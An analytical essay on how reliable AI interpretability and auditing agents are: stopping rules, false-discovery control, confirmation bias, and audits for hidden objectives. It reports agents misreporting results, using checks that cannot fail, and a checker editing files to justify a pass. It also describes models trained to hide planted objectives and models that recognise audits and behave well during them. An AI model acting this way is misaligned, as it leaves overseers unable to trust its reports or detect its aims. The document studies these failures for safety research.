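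In one false positive, the agent meant to test whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits linked to interleukin-2. Its test showed only that variants affect RAB39A's own activity in a type of white blood cell. The p-value was tiny but had no bearing on whether RAB39A regulates interleukin-2.

An interpretability agent can easily make the same mistake. One of HyVE's plans proposed ablating a head to test whether it attends mainly to "x" tokens. If an agent runs that test, the damage to the output should add nothing to the total. The agent's memory could also violate the assumption about sequential information, because an agent that saw a published analysis of the circuit during training may know the results of its experiments before it bets on them.

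### How many tests a claim needs

Doing better than a coin flip is a very low standard. To show that a description is right more than 90% of the time, the agent has to rule out an accuracy of 90% or less. A description with exactly 90% accuracy makes n correct predictions in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 29, so 29 correct predictions in a row are enough at the 5% significance level.

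| Claim | Straight hits needed |
|---|---|
| More than 90% accurate | 29 |
| More than 99% accurate | 299 |
| More than 99.9% accurate | 2,995 |

The same numbers work for an agent that can stop at any time. For the 90% claim, a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes everything on each prediction multiplies the total by 1/0.9 for a hit and by 0 for a miss, and reaches £20 after 29 straight hits. A single miss loses all the money, even if the description is 98% accurate. A more cautious gambler multiplies the total by 0.98/0.9 for a hit and by 0.02/0.1 for a miss, and reaches £20 after 36 straight hits, or after 55 hits and one miss.

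By this standard, InterpAgent's tests are very small. InterpAgent writes 24 texts, but its detection metric uses only five that activate the feature and five that don't. A perfect score on those ten texts rules out an accuracy below about 74%, and a perfect score on all 24 would raise that bound only to about 88%. Both figures assume that one description was tested once, not that it was chosen as the best of five.

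### What the guarantee leaves out

An e-value measures evidence against one null hypothesis, on the kind of inputs the agent sampled. In the spam filter's original test set, every email has both a link and a prize or neither, so "it flags links" and "it flags prizes" each make seven correct predictions in a row, and the bet on each grows to £26.84. Both predict better than a coin flip on these emails, so the guarantee holds, but neither correctly describes the filter.

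After 299 emails of this kind, the agent could also claim more than 99% accuracy, but the claim would fail on emails that mention only a prize. Someone who wants a forecast could fix this by sampling randomly from the emails the filter will receive, though rare cases would still hardly appear.

The arithmetic gives the agent no incentive to look for emails on which the explanations disagree, and the agent can finish sooner by avoiding them. It can get its seven hits for a "ground transport" feature by testing easy cases such as "bus" and "onion", whereas "submarine" and "horse" would be more likely to expose an error in the description. Language models also tend to choose tests that they expect to confirm their hypothesis. Someone other than the agent could choose the test inputs, as in SAEScientist-Bench, or the agent could state in advance which near misses it will include.

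### When another experiment isn't worth its cost

A different rule is to stop when the next experiment would teach the agent less than it costs. To apply it, the agent gives each hypothesis a probability and measures its uncertainty by the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the experiment, weighted by how likely each result is. The agent runs the experiment with the largest gain for its cost, and stops when no remaining experiment gains enough to be worth running.

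Suppose an agent considers three explanations of a spam filter equally likely. The filter might flag emails that contain links, emails that mention prizes, or emails that do either. The agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Testing an email with both a link and a prize has an expected information gain of zero, because all three explanations predict that the filter will flag it. If the agent instead tests an email with only a link, the filter has a 2/3 chance of flagging it, which would leave two explanations and 1 bit of uncertainty. It has a 1/3 chance of not flagging it, which would leave only the prize explanation and no uncertainty. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.667 bits, and the expected gain is 1.585 − 0.667, or about 0.918 bits, which gives the agent a reason to choose the link-only email.

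The rule fails if the true explanation isn't on the list. Suppose the list contains "links" and "prizes" but not "either one". The agent tests an email with only a link, and the filter flags it. This rules out "prizes", so "links" has a probability of 100% and the entropy is zero. The expected gain from every further experiment is also zero, so the agent stops without testing an email with only a prize, which would have exposed the mistake.

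The agent could reserve some probability for "none of these". If it starts with 45% on "links", 45% on "prizes" and 10% on an unknown explanation that might predict anything, then the first result leaves "links" at 90% and the unknown explanation at 10%. Testing the email with only a prize now has an expected gain of 0.19 bits, which is worth a fraction of a cent. But the gain depends on the 10%, and the agent has no good way to estimate how likely it is to have missed the true explanation. A smaller reserve or a more expensive experiment could still make it stop.

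### Labelling thousands of features

Even with a 5% false-positive rate, more than 5% of the accepted explanations can be wrong. Suppose agents label 10,000 features, and 1,000 of the labels are good while 9,000 are no better than chance. If 80% of the good labels and 5% of the useless ones pass, the agents accept 800 good labels and 450 useless ones, so 36% of the accepted labels are useless. Huang and colleagues point out that in the extreme case where every hypothesis is false, every discovery is false too.

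The strictest remedy, Bonferroni's correction, divides α by the number of labels. To keep the chance of any false discovery among 10,000 labels at 5%, the threshold rises from 20 to 200,000, which takes 26 straight hits if each multiplies the total by 1.6. A looser remedy controls the false-discovery rate, the average share of accepted labels that are false. The e-value version, called eBH, finds the largest k for which the k highest totals are all at least M / (kα), where M is the number of labels and α is the target rate, and accepts those k labels. With a target of 10% and 800 of the 10,000 labels accepted, each accepted label needs a total of at least 125, or eleven straight hits.

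An agent that labels one feature among thousands therefore has to continue well past the point at which it could stop if it were labelling only that one. If every agent in the example stopped as soon as its total reached 20, the 1,250 accepted labels would have totals of around 27. But eBH would require totals of at least 10,000 / (1,250 × 0.1), or 80, so none of the labels would pass.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied false-discovery control directly to features. The study tested which of the 512 most active features, out of 32,768 in the language model Pythia-70M, help to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a knockoff, an artificial copy that correlates with the other features as the original does but has no information of its own about the review. A classifier then received both the features and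 their knockoffs.

Let W be the weight that the classifier gives to the feature minus the weight it gives to the knockoff, ignoring signs. A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of clear losses estimates the number of false wins. The method sets the lowest threshold t that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

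The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have lost by that margin, since 12 would have pushed the ratio above 0.1.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and 75% don't. The method supports only a claim about the 129 features that passed, because an informative feature can still fail if there is too little data or another feature carries the same information. The method's guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features accurately, but the study drew them from a normal distribution. Sparse autoencoder features are zero most of the time and never negative, so a normal distribution fits them poorly.

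Even perfect knockoffs would test only whether a feature is associated with sentiment, not whether "positive sentiment" correctly describes it. The difference can be large. When InterpAgent searched for features related to Romance languages, its statistical screen, which like knockoffs controls the false-discovery rate, returned 2,453 candidates. A language model then checked each candidate for specificity and relevance, and kept 18.

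## Conclusions that an agent's evidence does not support

A stopping rule limits how often chance results mislead an agent. It doesn't help if the agent's tests have no bearing on its explanation, or if the agent reports something other than what it found. A conclusion is premature if the agent ran too few tests to support it. It is unjustified if no result of those tests could have refuted it, and misreported if the agent's own code and data don't support what it wrote.

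MAIA settled on a neuron's meaning too early, after one underwater scene. People make this mistake too, as Haklay and colleagues found when they checked the "previous-token head" on ordinary texts.

*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes an agent that claimed to have validated its findings about a task like the Mary-and-John one but had run no experiment on the model. Its code only checked whether a component appeared in a list, so the result would have been the same whatever the model did.

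*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent misstated its conclusion when it tried to reproduce the Mary-and-John circuit. The agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but in its own results the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative figure means that the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name.

More data helps only when a conclusion is premature. The agent with the list could repeat its check a thousand times and learn nothing. Someone has to ask which result would have counted against a conclusion to tell whether it is unjustified, and open the files to tell whether it was misreported.

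### Tests that expect a yes

Agents reach unjustified conclusions partly because of how they choose their tests. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Six people were right the first time they announced a rule. These six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 among the others.

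In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models play a similar game. On each of 45 turns, the model states its guess at the hidden rule, proposes a triple and learns whether it fits the rule. One game starts from (−9, 55, −71), which fits several rules, including "all odd" and "at least one multiple of 3".

Suppose the hidden rule is "at least one multiple of 3" and the model guesses "all odd". If it proposes (1, 3, 5), the answer is yes, as the guess predicts, so the model doesn't find out that its guess is wrong. Proposing (2, 3, 4) would show the mistake, because the answer is also yes but the guess predicts no.

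All eleven models tested more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. The ratio of guess-breaking to guess-fitting triples ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so between 58% and 88% of a model's tests would get a yes if its guess was right. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often.

Testing an example that fits a guess can still refute the guess. The triple (1, 5, 7) fits "all odd", but the answer would be no. Whether such tests are useful depends on how the guess is wrong. If an agent thinks a neuron responds to bow ties, more pictures of bow ties could show that the label is too broad, perhaps because the neuron ignores bow ties on pets. To find out that the label is too narrow, the agent needs a picture that should leave the neuron inactive, such as a necktie. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, which are the hardest to find by testing examples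 that fit the guess, so their game probably makes this habit look more harmful than it would be with an even mix of broad and narrow rules.

They tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" is an instruction to pick one property of the last triple and propose a triple that is opposite in that respect. "Dual goal" is an instruction to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The table gives the average share of games in which the models found the rule, calculated from each model's published results.

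| Models | No added prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that reason at length before answering | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five that answer directly | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues' headline result, an average improvement from 42% to 56%, holds only for the six reasoning models. For the other five, one prompt helped slightly and the other lowered performance.

Confirming tests are only part of the problem. When the researchers switched on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, the model's success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. It chose more confirming tests but presumably drew better conclusions from the answers.

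Training can also make the habit of looking for opposites more permanent. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the tests it had proposed under the "think in opposites" prompt, and it then did better on a different puzzle without the prompt. It also got better at correcting itself in mathematics, solving 60% of a set of competition problems within six attempts, up from 33%. A larger model's gains in mathematics were too small to distinguish from chance.

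### Evidence that goes unused

A good test doesn't help if the agent ignores the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown ions in a solution. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%.

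These percentages come from 626 of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three models under test, read each run in short, overlapping stretches. It labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement and so on, then drew arrows between steps that depended on each other. A program searched the resulting graph for patterns and counted evidence as ignored if the agent collected it but no arrow showed the agent using it.

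The 68% therefore depends on arrows Claude did not draw. Claude was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and because it saw only a short stretch at a time, it could easily miss a result the agent used much later. Three experts checked 25 runs and agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items. But they seem to have rated the labels and arrows Claude produced, so their agreement would not reveal any it left out.

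A single unused result is also enough for a run to count as ignoring evidence, so agents that collect more evidence are more likely to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three, ignored evidence in 81% of its runs, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 35%. Yet Claude revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41% of runs, and GPT-OSS-120B in 13%. The 26% figure has a different weakness, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. A more direct measure of bad reasoning is how often an agent met evidence against its hypothesis and neither revised it nor proposed another. That happened in 8% to 24% of runs, depending on the model, which is still too often to trust an agent's conclusions without checking them.

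None of the eight domains was interpretability. In the closest task, the agent works out a hidden network of resistors by measuring the resistance between pairs of points. Agents ignored evidence less often in tasks like this, which require a hypothesis, than in tasks with a set procedure (60% versus 82%). With the larger language models, HyVE had more trouble testing its hypotheses about neural networks than drawing them from its observations. So the percentages probably don't apply to interpretability, though the failure to follow up contrary evidence may.

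Ríos-García and colleagues argue that only better training can fix these problems, because the software around the model accounted for just 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model explained. But the two versions of the software differed mainly in how the agent formatted its tool calls. Neither made the agent look for contrary evidence, as the prompts in *Failing to Falsify* did with some success. Another experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues supports their argument better. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, and in the domains that require hypotheses, this helped only when the agents received almost the whole run.

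### Hints, bad starts and dead ends

An agent's starting point also affects what it finds. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about 1,000 invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents. The agents could search the documents and choose which to open. In some runs the user added a wrong suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

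The suggestion lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points, mainly because its searches stopped finding documents that supported the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15 points even though it opened those documents about as often as before. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Hypotheses that the agents wrote themselves lowered accuracy less, so the agents may have been partly deferring to the user.

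Agents also gave the wrong answer more often when a document supporting it came first in the search results, by between 8 and 66 points for nine of the models. When the agents received all the evidence at once, the order had almost no effect, though that version of the task was also easier in other ways. Dead ends had a large effect on one model, Qwen3-Next, which switched to a better line of search in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant steps but in only 23.5% after ten steps down a dead end.

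Nobody has run these experiments on interpretability agents, but the same situations arise. A researcher might ask an agent to check whether a head attends to the previous token, or show it the strongest activations first. A useful comparison would be an agent that starts with no suggested label or sees the results in a different order.

Telling an agent to look for contrary evidence does not reliably stop it from drawing unsupported conclusions. With that instruction, the model GLM-5 became 30 points more accurate, though it opened contrary documents hardly more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. We therefore can't infer that contrary evidence influenced an agent's answer just because the agent collected it.

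### Agents that find the flaw and publish anyway

The same problems appear when agents carry out whole research projects. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, turned published papers from seven fields into 100 research tasks and ran eight combinations of model and software on each. An AI judge then examined all the files from the 800 runs for 45 patterns of failure. These five were among the most common:

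| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its work but didn't revise its conclusion | 82.5% |
| It overstated its results or hid negative ones | 78.1% |
| Its method didn't support its conclusion | 77.5% |
| It described a method that its code didn't carry out | 72.1% |
| It used a validation that couldn't fail, or a similar shortcut | 69.0% |

Most of these were misreported or unjustified conclusions. Stopping early was a much smaller problem and, together with two related patterns, made up about 3% of all the failures the judge recorded.

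The judge probably overcounted some patterns. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 15% of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not found. Software also sent the judge's analyses back if they lacked depth, which may have led it to find more problems. The most striking figure, 82.5%, comes from a group of patterns that Fei and colleagues treat with less confidence because experts found them harder to agree on. The mismatches between report and code are easier to verify, since both are in the same folder.

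*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions of two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. For each question, the agent received six days, $3,000 of language model credit and additional computing credit. It did all the engineering without help and wrote a paper on each question. The researchers who had written the original papers, and so knew the questions well, reviewed the agent's papers. They scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

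The agent often drew conclusions prematurely. It tested its hypotheses on small datasets, some of which it had made up itself, and presented the negative results as findings. A small test can miss a real effect, so a negative result from one is weak evidence that the effect is absent. The agent could have run larger tests, since it spent less than half of its credit in both projects. It also gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

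The agent sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and continued in the same direction. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) report a slightly better result from four attempts to produce a paper with AI agents. Three failed, and an experimental venue for AI-written research accepted the fourth.

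In both larger studies, agents often identified a problem but did not act on it. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could block a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, but they did not test this. An agent could satisfy such a rule by adding a caveat. A caveat wouldn't make a paper worth publishing, but it could be enough for someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation, provided that the agent revises its main claim to include the caveat instead of leaving it further down.

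### Reviewing the work as well as the answer

A reader who sees only an agent's final explanation can't detect most of these faults. Bai and colleagues therefore built MechEvalAgent, an AI reviewer for interpretability research that reads the plan, code, data and report and also runs the code. It makes three kinds of check:

- **Coherence:** whether the agent carried out its plan, and whether the results support the conclusions.
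- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a second agent that can't see the report gets the same results.
- **Generalisability:** whether the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

Each check consists of yes-or-no questions. Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 projects. In ten, an agent had replicated published research, and in another ten it had worked on an open question. The remaining ten were by human researchers.

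In a replication involving the circuit that completes acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's outputs and the model's. MechEvalAgent reran the analysis and got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, and the human reviewer did not notice. The correct correlation was higher, but a reader would have assumed that the reported result covered the whole dataset.

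In a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, the agent claimed to have found an important circuit, but its results showed that ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The human reviewer wrote that the justification was insufficient, whereas MechEvalAgent identified the number that contradicted the claim. The research by people also had problems, including one project's published code, which lacked the tests of robustness to attack that its paper reported.

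MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of the questions. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the agent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Fei and colleagues also found that access to the files helped. Their judge found 81% of the failures that experts had identified, compared with 64% for a language model that saw only a transcript of the run.

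The 80% agreement is less impressive for questions about consistency than for questions about whether the code worked. Only about 27% of the answers to the consistency questions were failures, so a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with people on roughly 70% of them. The same reviewer would have agreed with people on only about 40% of the answers about whether the code worked, because 60% of those were failures.

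People found 87 problems in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that people had missed. It took half an hour to an hour per project, while people took over two hours on average. But not all of the 51 are serious. Much of the disagreement was about redundant code. MechEvalAgent flagged cases where an agent copied a block of code to run it on new inputs, and people didn't.

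The comparison's rules also helped MechEvalAgent find more problems than the human reviewers. It reviewed each project three times and recorded a problem if any run found one, while each project had only one human reviewer. If a single run raises a false alarm on 10% of sound items, three independent runs will raise at least one on 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). The three human reviewers rated MechEvalAgent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped write the paper, and each rated only one run per project.

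People were still better than MechEvalAgent at some things. They noticed that an agent had reported a neuron's score of +0.13 as though it covered the whole multilingual task, when it came from translation alone. Rerunning the code would not have revealed this mistake, because it would have produced the same number. People also required more evidence of generalisation than MechEvalAgent, which sometimes accepted a finding after checking only that the early layers of another model did roughly the same job.

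A project can pass every check of coherence and reproducibility and still have the wrong explanation. The agent in the spam filter example concluded from the original emails that the filter flags links. It ran a real experiment and reported it accurately, and a second agent would reproduce the result exactly. Only the generalisability check could expose the mistake, and only if MechEvalAgent tried an email that mentions a prize and has no link.

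### Who checks the checker

MechEvalAgent has some of the faults it is meant to find. In early versions, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access to the files and use version control to detect changes. When it was supposed to rerun code exactly, it sometimes altered the copy without mentioning it. It also marked some corrections as redundant code while noting in its explanation that they fixed an error. Tan, who worked on the system, said in 2025 that his team did not know how to evaluate it.

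Version control is a good safeguard because it works whether or not the checker follows instructions. Similarly, an ordinary program can rerun the code in a clean copy of the project, compare each number in the report with the output, and confirm that an ablation took place. Deciding whether the ablation was a sensible test of the explanation requires judgement, and a second language model may make the same mistake as the first.

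More reviews don't help much with shared mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 20% of faulty conclusions. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.8% (0.2³) of faulty conclusions would get past all three. But if half of each checker's misses came from a blind spot they all share, that 10% would get past all three, plus about 0.1% by coincidence. MechEvalAgent's three runs used the same model, so they reduce its random errors but not any blind spots it has.

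Shared mistakes also make a review look more thorough than it is. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals are in both. The same method gives a rough estimate of how many problems the people and MechEvalAgent both missed. People found 87 problems, MechEvalAgent found 118, and 67 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 87 × 118 / 67, or about 153. Together they found 138, which leaves about 15 that both missed. This assumes that every reported problem was real and that people and MechEvalAgent missed problems independently. Two copies of one model would produce almost identical lists, so the estimated number of missed problems would be close to zero even if both had missed many.

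An interpretability agent and its checker can make the same mistake if both have memorized published results. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had both memorized parts of the Mary-and-John circuit. If an agent fills a gap in its evidence with the published answer, a checker that has memorized the same answer may find the conclusion plausible and not look for the missing experiment. Bai and colleagues suspect that memorization led to the "strongly supports" verdict, which MechEvalAgent caught because the results included the −4.2% figure. Bai and colleagues used only one kind of checker and suggest that future work combine different models.

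Researchers could measure which faults a checker misses by planting some in sound research records. They might change a number in one report, delete an ablation from the code behind another, and replace a validation in a third with a check that can't fail. If the checker caught 45 of 50 altered numbers but only 5 of 50 checks that can't fail, its approval would be good evidence that the agent had reported its results accurately but poor evidence that the results supported the explanation. The test would only cover the kinds of faults that the researchers thought to plant.

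## Concluding that a model hides nothing

Some agents search a model for hidden objectives or behaviours before its developer releases it. An agent that finds one can prove it with a few examples that anybody can rerun. Finding nothing could mean either that the model hides nothing or that the agent looked in the wrong places, so a failed search is evidence of absence only to the extent that the agent would have found something if it were there.

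The claim that a model hides nothing covers every input, which makes it the hardest kind for an agent to support. A failed search is stronger evidence when the agent usually finds what is hidden, so researchers measure how often it succeeds on models in which they have planted something.

### A model with a secret aim

Anthropic first tried this with human auditors. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in a reward model, a system that scores a model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to *Auditing hidden objectives*, they trained it on 47 such errors and held back five more to check whether it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model. The language model readily admitted this aim at first, so the researchers also trained it never to admit it.

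Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, which the fourth team lacked. That team could only chat with the model, not inspect its internals, so its failure doesn't show which kind of access mattered more. But the three successful teams all found documents in the training data that pointed to the objective.

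In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave the same problem to an agent with chat, a search tool for the training data and interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, which a check confirmed. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, as MAIA did with the underwater scene. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%, presumably because different agents fixated on different hypotheses.

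Pooling may have helped less than it could have. Four independent runs that each succeed 13% of the time would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If Anthropic pooled more than four runs, either the runs tended to fail together or the pooling step lost some correct answers. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same model, so both measured success rates may be too high.

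Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with its test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test with one hidden objective can't show how well agents find hidden behaviours in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models for *AuditBench*. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

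Every model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models then confessed when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 9% of test prompts for models trained on conversations and 51% for models trained on documents. To make the models more secretive, they trained half of them on conversations with the confessions removed. They trained the other half with KTO, a method that also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. In the first release of the models, KTO reduced confessions to about 1% and 2%, respectively.

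The investigator agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A judge counts the run as a success if any guess is right. The agent had 16 runs on each model with each set of tools. The table gives its average success rate with some of these sets. In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent receives all the results at once.

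| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, batch | The model continues a raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, batch | The model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch | The model's answer has to start with given words | 51.6% |
| The same three, one input at a time | | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of 50 conversations that another automated auditor found suspicious | 30.9% |
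| Honesty steering | Amplifies a direction in the model's activity associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The training method affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents without KTO, the easiest group, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations with KTO, the hardest. With batch text completion, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on both groups trained on documents. Its overall average with that tool was 58.0%, which implies only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve gave the agent a lower success rate than chat did.

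Interpretability tools helped only on the easiest group, where the five that read or change the model's activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by almost 4 points. In Anthropic's earlier game, by contrast, interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. AuditBench's agent could not search the training data, and a clue from a model's activations may be more useful to an agent that can look for matching documents.

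### Evidence that the agent doesn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent never called single-input text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Batch text completion reliably revealed certain behaviours in models trained on documents, but the agent found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs with the single-input version. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

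Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs its questions pursued possible problems raised in the summaries, such as self-preservation. With Petri, its success on one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37, but its success on another, agreeing with users' mistakes, rose from 17 of 64 to 41. Honesty steering did more harm because the steered models often made false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

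Even when the agent had the right evidence, it sometimes failed to think of the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the agent reported sycophancy.

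A tool's ability to reveal a behaviour in a separate test is currently a poor guide to whether an agent with that tool will find the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow this gap. An auditor who relies on a failed search needs to know how often the agent finds hidden behaviours when using those tools.

### What ten empty runs are worth

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and that an agent finds it in 15% of runs and never reports one in a clean model. If each run has an independent 15% chance of success, ten runs will all miss the behaviour in about 20% (0.85¹⁰) of the 100 models. Ten runs will then find nothing in about 20 models with a hidden behaviour and in all 900 clean ones. A model in which ten runs find nothing therefore has about a 2% chance (20/920) of having a hidden behaviour, down from 10% before the runs.

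An agent with a blind spot can have the same success rate. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models hide a behaviour, and that the agent always finds 15% of these behaviours and never finds the rest. The first run catches 15 models, and later runs catch no more. After ten runs that find nothing, the probability that a model hides a behaviour is 85/985, or about 9%, and it would still be 9% after a thousand runs.

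Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. With chat alone, AuditBench's agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs and the tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 17 of 64. In one model, it found opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. If the 100 guilty models had these three behaviours in equal numbers, ten runs on each would miss about 19 models, nearly all of them models that oppose AI regulation. Someone who used only the average success rate, 42%, would expect to miss fewer than one. A model with ten empty runs would have about a 2% chance of hiding something, rather than the 0.05% calculated from the average.

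Switching tools can therefore help more than repeating runs. With an activation oracle, which answers questions about a model's activations, the agent found the opposition to regulation in 14 of 16 runs. At that rate, one run would miss it 12.5% of the time, compared with about half the time for ten runs with chat alone.

The starting figure of 10% is a guess, since nobody knows how many models hide something. If it were 50%, ten independent runs that found nothing would still leave a 16% chance that the model hides something. AuditBench's success rates also don't transfer directly to a real audit. Every model in it had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew there was one and always finished with ten guesses. In a real audit, the agent has to be able to report that it found nothing, and the auditors need to know how often it reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

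### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. The narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, while a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planting may also partly explain why text completion succeeds. A model that has just been trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may simply reproduce them when asked to continue a text, but there would be no such documents about a flaw nobody knows exists.

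In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find. The researchers trained their models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental flaw may have no tendency to conceal it.

Because of a bug in the training data, some of the AuditBench models trained with KTO didn't stop at the end of an answer and went on to write the user's reply. The researchers discovered this when they scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviours they hadn't planted, and it appeared in 20% of them. In the worst model, it affected 66% of responses to a set of test prompts. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

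An agent that reported this flaw would have earned no credit, because the judge checked only for the planted behaviour. The flaw also shows that researchers who plant a behaviour in a model may not know everything else that is in it. Sheshadri and colleagues say their later checks can't rule out subtler unintended behaviours. They also don't know which of their training methods best imitates the difficulty of auditing future models, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

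### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises an audit may behave well until the audit is over. Suppose the model in the earlier example recognises 80% of runs as tests and shows no sign of the hidden behaviour in them. The agent's success rate then falls from 15% to 3%, and ten independent empty runs reduce the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 10% to about 8%. If the model recognises every run, the probability stays at 10%.

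Anthropic's models recognise many tests. In the June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates of this awareness as significant and says the awareness is "not always verbalized". An auditor who reads only the model's written reasoning will therefore underestimate how often it suspects a test.

Researchers can use interpretability to look for the suspicion inside the model and suppress it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic later tried the same on Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model. Other evaluations changed little.

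Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested makes a clean audit more informative, but only if the researchers suppress all of that awareness. If the model represents being tested in several ways and they find only one, it may still recognise the audit.

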